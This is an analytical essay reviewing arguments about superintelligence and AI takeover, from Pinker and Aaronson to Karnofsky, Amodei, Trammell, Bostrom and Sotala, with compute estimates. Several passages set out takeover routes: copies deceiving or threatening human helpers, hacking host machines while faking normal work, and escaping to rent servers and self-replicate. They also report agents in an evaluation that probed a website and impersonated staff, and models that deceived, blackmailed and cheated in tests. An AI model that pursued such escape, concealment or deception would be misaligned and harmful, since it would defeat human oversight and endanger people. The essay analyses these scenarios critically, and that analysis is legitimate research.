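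Pinker's next objection was mathematical. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so multiplying the speed of a search by a constant hardly helps. Suppose that a theory consists of $n$ yes-or-no choices, which gives $2^n$ theories to try. A searcher who becomes a thousand times faster can then handle only

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10$$

more choices in the same time. Someone who could have exhausted every theory with 60 choices in a lifetime could now exhaust every theory with 70. A search that would have taken $10^{30}$ years would still take $10^{27}$. Pinker concluded that science depends on searching the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, which takes quality of intelligence as well as speed.

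Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". Einstein didn't find relativity by trying every possible theory, and whatever shortcuts let him skip nearly all of them would be copied into the simulation before it was sped up. Aaronson could have imagined a mind with better shortcuts than Einstein's, but he didn't want to assume anything that might turn out to be impossible.

The rejoinder works, because Pinker's arithmetic applies to exhaustive search, which Einstein wasn't doing. But Aaronson's example has the shortcuts only because it copies a man who had them, and extra speed would not give them to a machine that lacked them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis illustrated this with a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. Running him a thousand times faster would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers.

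Davis also asked what would change if all of human history ran at a thousand times its normal speed, and answered, "So what?" If everybody sped up together, nobody would notice. But in Aaronson's example only the machines speed up, and people have to cope with a thousand years' worth of the machines' ideas in a single year.

### Waiting for the experiment

Pinker's last objection was that experiments limit how fast science can go. Particle accelerators, space probes, laboratories and clinical trials produce data at a rate the world determines, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Kelly had made the same complaint about "thinkism", and the arithmetic is the same as for Karnofsky's partly automated research. If experiments take a share $s$ of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking can make the whole project at most $1/s$ times as fast.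 When experiments take half the time, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project 1.998 times as fast, just under the limit of two.

Aaronson had already accepted that his AI Einstein would have to wait for what would feel like an excruciatingly long time while human physicists ran the experiments it suggested. The disagreement is about the size of $s$, which varies enormously between fields. Better thinking can reduce it by getting more out of existing data. The commenter Mateus Araújo argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough mind could have found it 43 years early, and general relativity 53 years early, without waiting for new experiments. Physicists would still have had to test the theories, but on Araújo's account most of the delay was thinking time.

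Pinker thought a mistaken picture of intelligence also led people to worry about the wrong dangers. If intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each AI system has its own hazards. One built to replace workers may cause mass unemployment, and one built to fool people may help criminals. Society would deal with these one at a time, as it does with falls, fires and drownings. He saw no reason for an intelligent tool to develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

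Aaronson replied that it would not need one. Humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, mostly because the animals were in the way or because people didn't care enough to protect them. He also asked Pinker to suppose that every AI system had a narrow goal, such as writing a popular book on cognitive science, but outperformed the best humans at it. People would then live in something like a giant preschool or retirement home run by AI, even if no machine wanted to rule them.

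### Superpowers and square circles

The second round followed a month later in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* The writer Sarah Constantin had challenged Pinker to reconcile his rejection of superintelligence with his defence of the general factor in human test scores. He answered that the general factor describes differences among people and has no bearing on AI.

He then compared superintelligence to "superpower". He argued that being able to define the word by listing Superman's abilities, such as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and to recognise a being who had them, doesn't mean that one advanced physiology provides them all. Nor does it mean that scaling up steroids, which do make people stronger and faster, would eventually produce superpower. Machines can already fly and see X-rays, but they use different technologies to do so, and the idea of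 superpower didn't help anyone invent them.

Pinker called superintelligence incoherent in the sense that it was not "physically realizable". He said he was not quibbling over a word. He granted that people could recognise superintelligence and could define it, just as they can define a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle.

Aaronson objected that these are different failings. He calls a concept coherent if we could recognise an example of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent, though physics presumably rules it out, but a square circle is not, because it is unclear what would count as one. If superintelligence is like the perpetual motion machine, the word has a meaning, and Pinker is claiming that no such thing will ever exist.

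That changed the question from what "superintelligence" means to whether it is feasible, and Pinker needed evidence that it isn't. No known law of physics rules out minds better than ours in the way that conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. Aaronson pointed out that the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply all restricted the size of the human brain, and that evolution never optimised it for algebraic number theory.

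In further replies, which Aaronson posted in the comments, Pinker focused on difficulty and cost. He said nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners are physically possible, and people in the 1960s expected to have them, but nobody is likely to build one because it would be very hard and of little use. Driving seems simple and the rewards for automating it are huge, yet Pinker thought machines were still years if not decades from surpassing human drivers. He argued that doing "everything" better than humans would mean solving a vast number of such problems.

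Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one "superpower" lay behind them all. This is a good reply to the Superman analogy, because a single mechanism, a machine that can run any program, does provide all these abilities. The sceptic would have been right about how hard each part was but wrong to think the device was incoherent. Still, the success of one general-purpose machine doesn't guarantee that another will succeed.

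Aaronson weakened his position in one respect by describing superintelligence as something as far beyond von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. This comparison treats understanding as a quantity that minds have in different amounts, an assumption he had avoided with the sped-up Einstein.

### What more Einstein would have bought

Aaronson had admitted that Einstein might not achieve much more in a thousand years than he did in one lifetime, but called this "a radical, non-obvious position". *Einstein-Years*, a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons, makes it look fairly reasonable. The only evidence of what Einstein would achieve with more years is what he did with the 76 he lived. After his great discoveries, he spent decades looking for a unified theory of physics and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress.

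The post attributes Einstein's later lack of success to his background, temperament and interests, not to old age. These traits suited the problems he solved, but later led him into work that went nowhere. On this view, genius is a match between a person and a problem, so one genius working for a thousand years would eventually stop making discoveries.

The post then defends Aaronson's argument by replacing Einstein with a simulated population of scientists that keeps producing new geniuses. A century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles, which Einstein would not have found by himself in the same time. Aaronson had made much the same change in his reply to Davis. The example also supports Pinker, however, because those physicists had particle accelerators.

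### Problems that are too hard

Pinker returned to the subject in an email exchange with the political writer Richard Hanania, prompted by Hanania's essay *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* The essay argues that extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns on most problems, because they are either so easy that it adds nothing or so hard that it barely helps. Hanania, who calls himself a complete novice on AI, puts taking over the world in the second group. He argues that a computer can master chess by playing against itself because the simulation and the game are the same thing. But nobody has an accurate simulation of world politics, and a machine could not check one against reality without already having a good deal of control over the world.

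In the exchange, Hanania suggested that arguments over the general factor of intelligence had primed people to see intelligence as a linear scale that extends across species and on to machines. Pinker went on to complain that people reasoning about AI risk start with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another" until their reasoning goes beyond all experience. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) includes the passage.

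This is a reasonable complaint about some scenarios. If a story has six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story is about 26% likely. The complaint is less convincing against the sped-up Einstein, which requires only that brains compute and that computers can run faster than brains. A story in which machines take over would require several more assumptions.

### The Riemann test

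In the comments of June 2022, Aaronson had said he would be convinced that the future belonged more to AI systems than to us if, for example, they proved the Riemann hypothesis, designed new fusion reactors from a vague description and wrote literary masterpieces by the thousand. He admitted he had no conclusive argument for this intuition, and suggested revisiting the question in a decade, if not sooner.

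The first of these feats took about four years. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. OpenAI had already released 372 results in one day in October, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, AI also proved a conjecture that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2009, as he describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

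Pinker's point about exponential search makes these results more impressive. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so no computer could have found a proof this long by trying them all, and the search needed good shortcuts. For the Riemann hypothesis, some of those shortcuts came from a human. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In other cases the AI supplied nearly everything. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes three computer scientists who solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They say OpenAI's Astra model generated their main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Claude and Astra are also general-purpose models,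 whereas Pinker had expected a separate gadget for each job.

Pinker was right that machines would not think like Einstein. In Harvard University's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he called ChatGPT "an alien intelligence" capable of astonishing feats, "but not in the manner of the human mind". In 2026, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, described part of an AI proof of a conjecture she had worked on for years as "some alien craziness".

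Mathematics is also the field where Pinker's point about experiments matters least. Checking a proof requires no particle accelerator or patients, so $s$ is close to zero, and a proof checker gives a machine the kind of perfect practice ground that Hanania found in chess. The delay comes afterwards, when people try to understand the result. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

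Medicine is close to the other extreme. A drug that AI discovers must still go through clinical trials, which usually take years, partly because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. A commenter on Hanania's essay recalled that scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines in roughly a weekend and then spent eight months testing them. By those figures, instant design would have shortened the project by less than 1%. The commenter blamed the delay on excessive caution. Rules can change, but even the most permissive regulator would have to wait for enough volunteers to be exposed to the virus.

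Some ideas can have large effects without a laboratory or a trial. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson expects some of the new algorithms to break encryption that people use today. He also writes that the past week had felt like the beginning of an AI singularity, and hopes it will "merely" be one for the corner of the world that involves hard maths problems. Pinker's argument about experiments somewhat supports that hope, though less for software than for medicine.

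The sped-up Einstein answers the charge that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, and by July Pinker was mostly arguing that it would never exist. But the example supports the conclusion that machines could come to do most of the world's thinking, which is different from showing that they would be dangerous. In Aaronson's AI-run retirement home, machines do most of the thinking and people survive. His point about extinct species explains why powerful machines could be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone, but it assumes that the machines would be powerful. He had allowed from the start that his fast thinkers would be "limited in their ability to manipulate the physical world", and speed alone does not explain how they would overcome that limit.

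## Many human-level copies working together

Aaronson kept the quality of a mind fixed and multiplied its speed, while Karnofsky multiplied the number of minds. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky granted that AI might never be much smarter than people and asked what would happen if it came to outnumber them.

The AI in Karnofsky's example has no body but can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He thought Bostrom's "superpowers" were a good reason to worry, but he didn't want his argument to depend on them. By "defeat" he meant that machines could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not just mislead people.

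### 300 million years of work

Training an AI system costs far more than running it, much as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than anyone spends on using it. When the training is over, the developer still has the chips and can run copies on them. Karnofsky took his figures from Cotra's biological anchors report. He assumed that a human-level system would arrive around 2036, take $10^{30}$ operations to train and need $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. The computation that trained it could then run it for

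$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

or, split between machines, could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky called this a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for ways to run on less of it, and he thought their number might quickly reach billions.

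The comparison understates the copies' working hours. They would run continuously, whereas a person with a full-time job works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. The copies would therefore work as many hours as roughly 1.3 billion full-time employees.

In another respect it is generous, because $10^{14}$ is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy. Karnofsky chose a low figure to fit an early arrival. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, the same calculation gives 32 million years of work. That would still be more than a hundred times Google's staff, but well under 1% of the world's workforce.

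Changing only the running cost is a little unfair to Karnofsky, though, because training consists largely of running the model on examples, so a model that costs more to run also costs more to train. He noted that Cotra's central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his own did.

The number of copies depends mostly on how many examples the model needs, because the chips that train it can then be used to run it. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated that the computation used to train GPT-3 could have run it to produce 900 billion tokens (words or parts of words). People think at about 380 words a minute, so that is about 3,400 years of human thought. Pinker complained that GPT-3 learned language far more slowly than children do, but its slow learning is also why its owner could run so many copies. Training a machine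 that learned as quickly as a child would require only enough chips to run a handful of copies.

### The same sum with real chips

The training run Karnofsky imagined was about a thousand times larger than any that companies had done by 2026. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly $10^{27}$ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

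Another way to redo the sum is to start from the chips companies use to run models. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for this purpose, enough for about $10^{25}$ operations a day. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at around 20 million H100s. If those chips ran as efficiently as OpenAI's, they could perform about 42 times as many operations a day.

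| Computing power | Copies running for a year at $10^{14}$ operations a second | The same at $10^{15}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's imagined training run | 320 million | 32 million |
| GPT-6 Astra's training run | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| Every AI chip in the world, May 2026 | 48 million | 4.8 million |

So no company in 2026 could run close to 300 million human-level copies, even if it knew how to build one. But Karnofsky was writing about 2036, and computing power has grown fast enough to make 300 million copies look reachable well before then. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, which would take them from $10^{27}$ operations to $10^{30}$ in a little over four years. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the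 world's chips could run 300 million copies by about 2028 using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, or by about 2030 using Cotra's.

All of these figures depend on $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$, which are guesses at how much computation human-level thought requires. Denain and colleagues tried to avoid such guesses by counting tokens. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, which equals the output of 80 million workers if a person gets through 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day of thinking. But on programming tasks with known human completion times, GPT-5 often used far more tokens than that rate implies, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, they estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million. That range is too wide to be very informative,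 and the estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers would ship from 2025 to 2027. They defined an agent as a continuously running session of a model like the ones behind today's coding tools. The full version of their study, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents running the best models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

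Li and Bye's estimate is close to Karnofsky's in size but is for a date nearly a decade earlier. However, Karnofsky's copies can do any remote job, while Li and Bye counted working hours and warned that the quality of the work varies.

The chips are also already in use serving customers. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A company that used all its hardware to run its own copies would have to turn away the customers who pay for that hardware.

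### What the number leaves out

The United States has about 340 million people, and it couldn't defeat the rest of the world combined. For Karnofsky's number to support his conclusion, the copies must also share an aim, act together against people, and avoid being switched off, none of which his calculation establishes.

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people kept designing AI systems that coordinated to overthrow humanity, and he saved the reasons for later essays. He argued that anyone who accepted that such systems would win should already be worried, because people don't usually keep around things that could end civilisation if they tried.

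This is a decent argument for looking into the question, but it doesn't settle it. A country's army could usually overthrow its government if all the soldiers decided to. People live with that because they have some idea of what soldiers want and why they obey. Whether they can have similar confidence in AI depends on how its aims form, and we can't learn that from the number of copies.

Copies of a single model have the same parameters, so if training gave the original a hidden aim, all of them probably have it. That makes them more likely to share an aim than 300 million people would be. But identical copies can still work against each other when different users give them opposing instructions, as when two companies use the same model to negotiate a contract with each other.

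Karnofsky considered the objection that AI would be spread across many companies and governments, whose systems would hold each other in check. He replied that a balance of power wouldn't help if the machines were willing to side with each other against people, because only the total numbers and resources on each side would then matter. His reply is right if the machines would do that, but the objector doubts that machines built by rivals would take the same side.

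He put more work into the problem of shutdown. If the machines' hostility became obvious, people could attack the few places where most of the servers are. The machines would therefore need a headquarters, some property where they could run safely. The Cold Takes essay has an appendix on how they might get one:

- They could recruit human allies by deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment, and have them rent servers and buy land.
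- They could break into the computers they already run on and fake the signs of ordinary work, while using the machines for something else.
- If armies had already given them drones to operate, they could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

Until then they would mostly behave, just as people planning a revolution wait for an opening rather than launch doomed attacks. Karnofsky didn't think keeping the number of copies small would solve the problem. As long as anyone could rent a lot of computing power, one escaped system could make money, rent servers through a few human helpers, and copy itself. He described such a world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks."

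Karnofsky called the appendix speculative. He also expected scattered incidents in which AI systems were caught trying to steal, lie or exploit security holes, but didn't expect these to make the world give up AI. Some such incidents have happened. In October 2026, AI agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They reached no private data. The incidents are evidence that agents will sometimes attempt the kind of thing he described, but a few agents probing a website is very different from millions of them secretly cooperating. Skill at hacking or persuasion is also not the same as power over the world, and any version of the argument has to explain how one would lead to the other.

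### Faster copies, then cleverer ones

Later writers kept Karnofsky's numbers but gave each copy more ability. Steinhardt extrapolated from trends in 2023 to forecast the properties of "GPT2030", a hypothetical language model. He estimated that its developer would have enough computation for 1.8 million years of work at human speed (range 400,000 to 10 million). He also expected each copy to work five times as fast as a person, so 1.8 million copies could finish that work in 2.4 months.

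Developers can run fewer copies at higher speed. Steinhardt estimates that they can make a model $k^2$ times faster if they accept $1/k$ as much total work. With $k = 5$, the copies would work 125 times as fast as people, and GPT2030 could do 360,000 years of work in three days. Copies can also pool what they learn. A million of them learning at human speed would gain about 2,500 years of experience every day, which the developer could pass on to all of them.

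Steinhardt's estimate of the total work is well over a hundred times lower than Karnofsky's. He thought his estimate was lower than similar ones mainly because he expected developers to run short of human-written text. The number of copies depends on the amount of training data, so a shortage means fewer copies.

He also warned against thinking of GPT2030 as a "sped-up human". He expected it to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, and to struggle with some things that people find easy. He thought mathematics research would suit it best, and the AI proofs of 2026 support that view, several years ahead of his date.

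Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further by assuming that each copy is more capable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats his definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use a computer in every way a person can and work by itself for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or as a team. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

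In the 2026 essay, he asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a large state when such a country appears. Its 50 million inhabitants are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as we do. In his view, the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

Amodei also says more than Karnofsky's 2022 essay does about why human-level AIs might choose to take over. He rejects the argument that training inevitably makes AI seek power, because he thinks it treats a vague story about incentives as a proof. He is concerned because developers can't reliably control what they train, and models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating in tests. He expects some of a model's odd behaviour to be coherent and persistent, and thinks some of that may be destructive. This makes it more believable that many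 copies would share the aim of taking over, but doesn't establish how likely that is.

But Amodei also drops the concession that made Karnofsky's argument interesting. A critic who doubts that anything can be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in general will have the same doubt about 50 million copies. Amodei lists the fields, so one can read him as claiming superiority at a set of tasks rather than a high place on a single scale, but his phrase "in terms of pure intelligence" makes that reading harder.

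### A population that grows 25-fold a year

Karnofsky's feedback loop, in which copies pay for more copies, depends on how quickly their number can grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, tried to estimate this from existing trends. They measure "AI research effort" by asking how many human researchers, working remotely, would make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. For AI they multiply two trends:

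$$10\ (\text{cheaper running of a model}) \times 2.5\ (\text{more computing power}) = 25$$

If AI and humans contributed equally to research one year, AI would contribute about 25 times as much as humans the next, and the total would be 13 times as large. They expect growth to slow over a decade as companies run into limits on electricity and chips, but they still think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

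Newer data support both trends. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Li's figure for computing capacity is 2.6-fold. (Multiplying these overstates the growth a little, because cheaper chips count in both.)

The weak point is that the price falls this fast only for "a given level of performance", meaning work that last year's model could already do. Most people want this year's model, which may cost as much to run as last year's did when it was new, so the number of copies of the *best* model grows much more slowly than 25-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that users prefer the best models, but they take this as a sign that developers gain even more from making models smarter than from running more of them, so they treat 25-fold as a minimum. They may well be right, but the argument then relies on models getting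 smarter, which it previously did not.

They also concede in a note that one could reasonably disagree with their assumption that research effort rises in step with the number of AI researchers.

### A hundred Einsteins

The economist Phil Trammell disagrees with that assumption. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful parts and then combine the results. A country that doubles its workers, factories and land can make at least twice as many cars, because it can do everything twice. But two research teams that make the same discovery have produced no more than one team would have.

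Trammell asks the reader to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people work at once. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology" and proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

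This changes what happens when automated researchers improve AI. If the tools for dividing work improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, progress speeds up as the usual models predict. If the tools improve more slowly, progress may still speed up, but less. If they improve more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising. Trammell thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion anyway, but he objects that forecasters have left out a quantity that could determine when it comes.

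Another problem is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to work out quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

A standard result in statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose $N$ copies estimate the same quantity, all equally accurate, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is $\rho$. Averaging their answers is only as good as averaging those of

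$$N_{\text{independent}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. If $\rho$ were just 0.1, an invented figure, 300 million copies would be worth ten independent opinions. Adding another billion would change almost nothing.

The formula applies when the copies all answer the same question. It matters much less when they have separate jobs, such as searching different programs for security holes, though they may all overlook the same kind of hole. The formula therefore affects some parts of Karnofsky's argument more than others. Hacking and persuading people split easily into separate jobs, while designing a new weapon and building factories involve long chains of steps that must happen in order.

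Correlation also has opposing effects on his argument, because identical copies are worse at research than an equally large group of different minds but more likely to share an aim. Developers could make the copies more varied, and Trammell expects AI teams to eventually be more diverse than human ones. A more varied population would do better research but would presumably find it harder to keep a conspiracy together.

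In some kinds of work, numbers are a poor substitute for ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a 1999 chess game to show how much a better mind can be worth. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat "the world", a team for which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. The example is awkward for Karnofsky's argument, because the AI copies he describes are no better than the people they would be fighting.

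### Who manages 300 million workers?

The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, so nobody has run an organisation a hundred times that size. Someone has to decide what each worker does, prevent duplicated work, and notice when a worker goes wrong.

Steinhardt's forecast shows how much human supervision many copies could need. He guessed that GPT2030 would work for several human days before a person had to reset or redirect it. If that means three days, 1.8 million years of work would require about 220 million interventions. If each took half an hour, about 260,000 people would have to supervise full time for the 2.4 months that the work lasted.

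Copies could supervise other copies, and in some ways they should be easier to organise than people. Trammell points out that they can start with identical knowledge and read each other's notes without years of training. He expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research from people. But copies that supervise other copies will miss many of their mistakes if they have the same blind spots.

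Experiments could measure how far teams of agents outperform single ones. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train a small language model, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some point additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work, and researchers could test whether better coordination tools moved that point. In July 2026 he wrote that researchers had barely studied the question. Until they do, the claim that 300 million copies would produce 300 million times the output of one copy is a guess.

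There must also be enough work to pay for the copies. Karnofsky imagined them earning what scientists, software engineers and financial traders earn. But traders earn so much partly because there are few good ones, and a hundred million copies trading on the same ideas would compete away most of the profit. Li and Bye find a similar problem in the AI companies' plans. If a fifth of the new chips' capacity earned money at current prices, the companies would take in between \$2.6 and \$5.3 trillion a year. Even if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about \$1 trillion by the end of 2027. If prices fell, the copies would find more work, but each would earn less and so take longer to pay for more copies.

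### Human-level at what?

The argument starts with a system that can do almost everything a remote worker can. But if AI's abilities are as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, it may never pass through such a stage. It could be superhuman at some parts of the job long before it is adequate at others.

In late 2026, in the same month that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of AI capabilities. A country of 100 million such AI workers would have more mathematical talent than the rest of the world but might still be unable to run a small research institute.

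Until the last gap in the AIs' abilities closes, their unevenness limits Karnofsky's argument, because adding copies adds only more of what they can already do. If taking over the world requires a task that none of them can do, 300 million of them can't take over either, unless they can get people to do that task for them.

Once an AI system's weakest skill reaches human level, its other skills will probably be far above it. Steinhardt made this point about video recognition, expecting models to be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking by the time they could follow a video as well as a person. Karnofsky's "merely human-level" copies may therefore never exist, because the first machines to match people at every skill would be much stronger than his argument requires. This doesn't weaken the argument, which needs only that the copies be *at least* as good as a skilled person at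 each relevant task. But the human-level assumption simplifies the case and isn't a forecast of what companies will build.

### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

Karnofsky put "superintelligence" in quotation marks and used it for abilities vastly beyond those of humans. Bostrom used the word more broadly, to include collective superintelligence, meaning a group that far outperforms any existing one even if no member is smarter than a person. A well-organised population of billions of human-level copies would qualify. Karnofsky dropped Bostrom's quality superintelligence and kept the collective kind under a plainer description. Steinhardt added speed, and Amodei combined quality, collective and speed superintelligence.

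The first 300 million copies wouldn't qualify, however, because humanity is itself a collective intellect with a workforce more than ten times as large. The copies would have to multiply and organise themselves well enough to use their numbers. Bostrom had said that a collective does best on work that splits into parallel parts, so the original idea already included Trammell's objection about dividing research.

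The idea is partly Bostrom's under another name, but that isn't a weakness, because the single-scale objection was never strong against claims about the number of copies. Describing the copies as "as good as a skilled person at each of these tasks" compares them with people one task at a time, so Karnofsky's version answers the objection. But it concludes only that human-level copies could take control if they shared an aim, could organise themselves in enormous numbers and could keep people from switching them off. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold growth needs no single scale either, but by itself it supports a conclusion about the pace of research, not about whether AIs could take control. Amodei's country of geniuses still relies partly on a single scale, because its inhabitants have to be smarter than everyone else, however many of them there are.

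## Decisive strategic advantage and the gap between capability and power

Karnofsky's millions of copies would be dangerous only if they could win. Bostrom's term for being in a position to win is "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An AI, a company or a government could hold such an advantage without ever using it. Intelligence is not part of the definition, so a highly intelligent machine with no access to the outside world would not qualify, even though a much less intelligent one with an unstoppable weapon would.

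The advantage also depends on the opposition. The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today.

Even with hindsight, people disagree about who has had a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for the reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had atom bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found it much harder to dominate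 the rest.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argued that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs.

### A few abilities might be enough

An AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to achieve world domination, which is what a decisive strategic advantage requires. For example, an AI that wiped out civilisation and destroyed itself in the same attack would never have had that advantage. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore proposed a weaker condition called a "major strategic advantage", which is large enough to threaten a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths.

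Kaj Sotala also thought writers on AI risk were wrong to consider only superintelligence. They focus on it because they assume it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires, but he argues that a machine with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though he says there are probably more. He uses the idea to answer the single-scale objection, arguing that an AI would not need to be superintelligent in every dimension, "just the ones we care about".

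This fills a gap in Russell's comparison with chimpanzees, which left open which human abilities had mattered. But how dangerous an ability is depends on circumstances. For example, how good an AI must be at biological warfare to cause a catastrophe depends on how good the world is at stopping epidemics. Sotala also notes that anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war using ordinary human intelligence. That is a fair argument against waiting for superintelligence, but all of the danger in the example comes from the authority.

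An AI might also act before it was sure of winning if it expected a rival AI to move first, since its chances could be even worse later. Sotala imagines many such systems escaping and doing terrible damage before people contain them.

### What a lead is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, asked how far ahead a project would have to be to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Many people expected AI to advance gradually in many places at once, so that no project could ever beat all the others. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo agreed that progress would be gradual and widespread but argued that one project could still beat the rest. He borrowed Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

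The effect of speed is easy to calculate. If some useful quantity, such as the number of drones a country can build in a day, doubles every $D$ months, a country that is $L$ months ahead has

$$2^{L/D}$$

times as much of it as its rival. A six-month lead is worth a factor of four if the doubling time is three months. If the doubling time is twenty years, the same lead is worth less than 2%.

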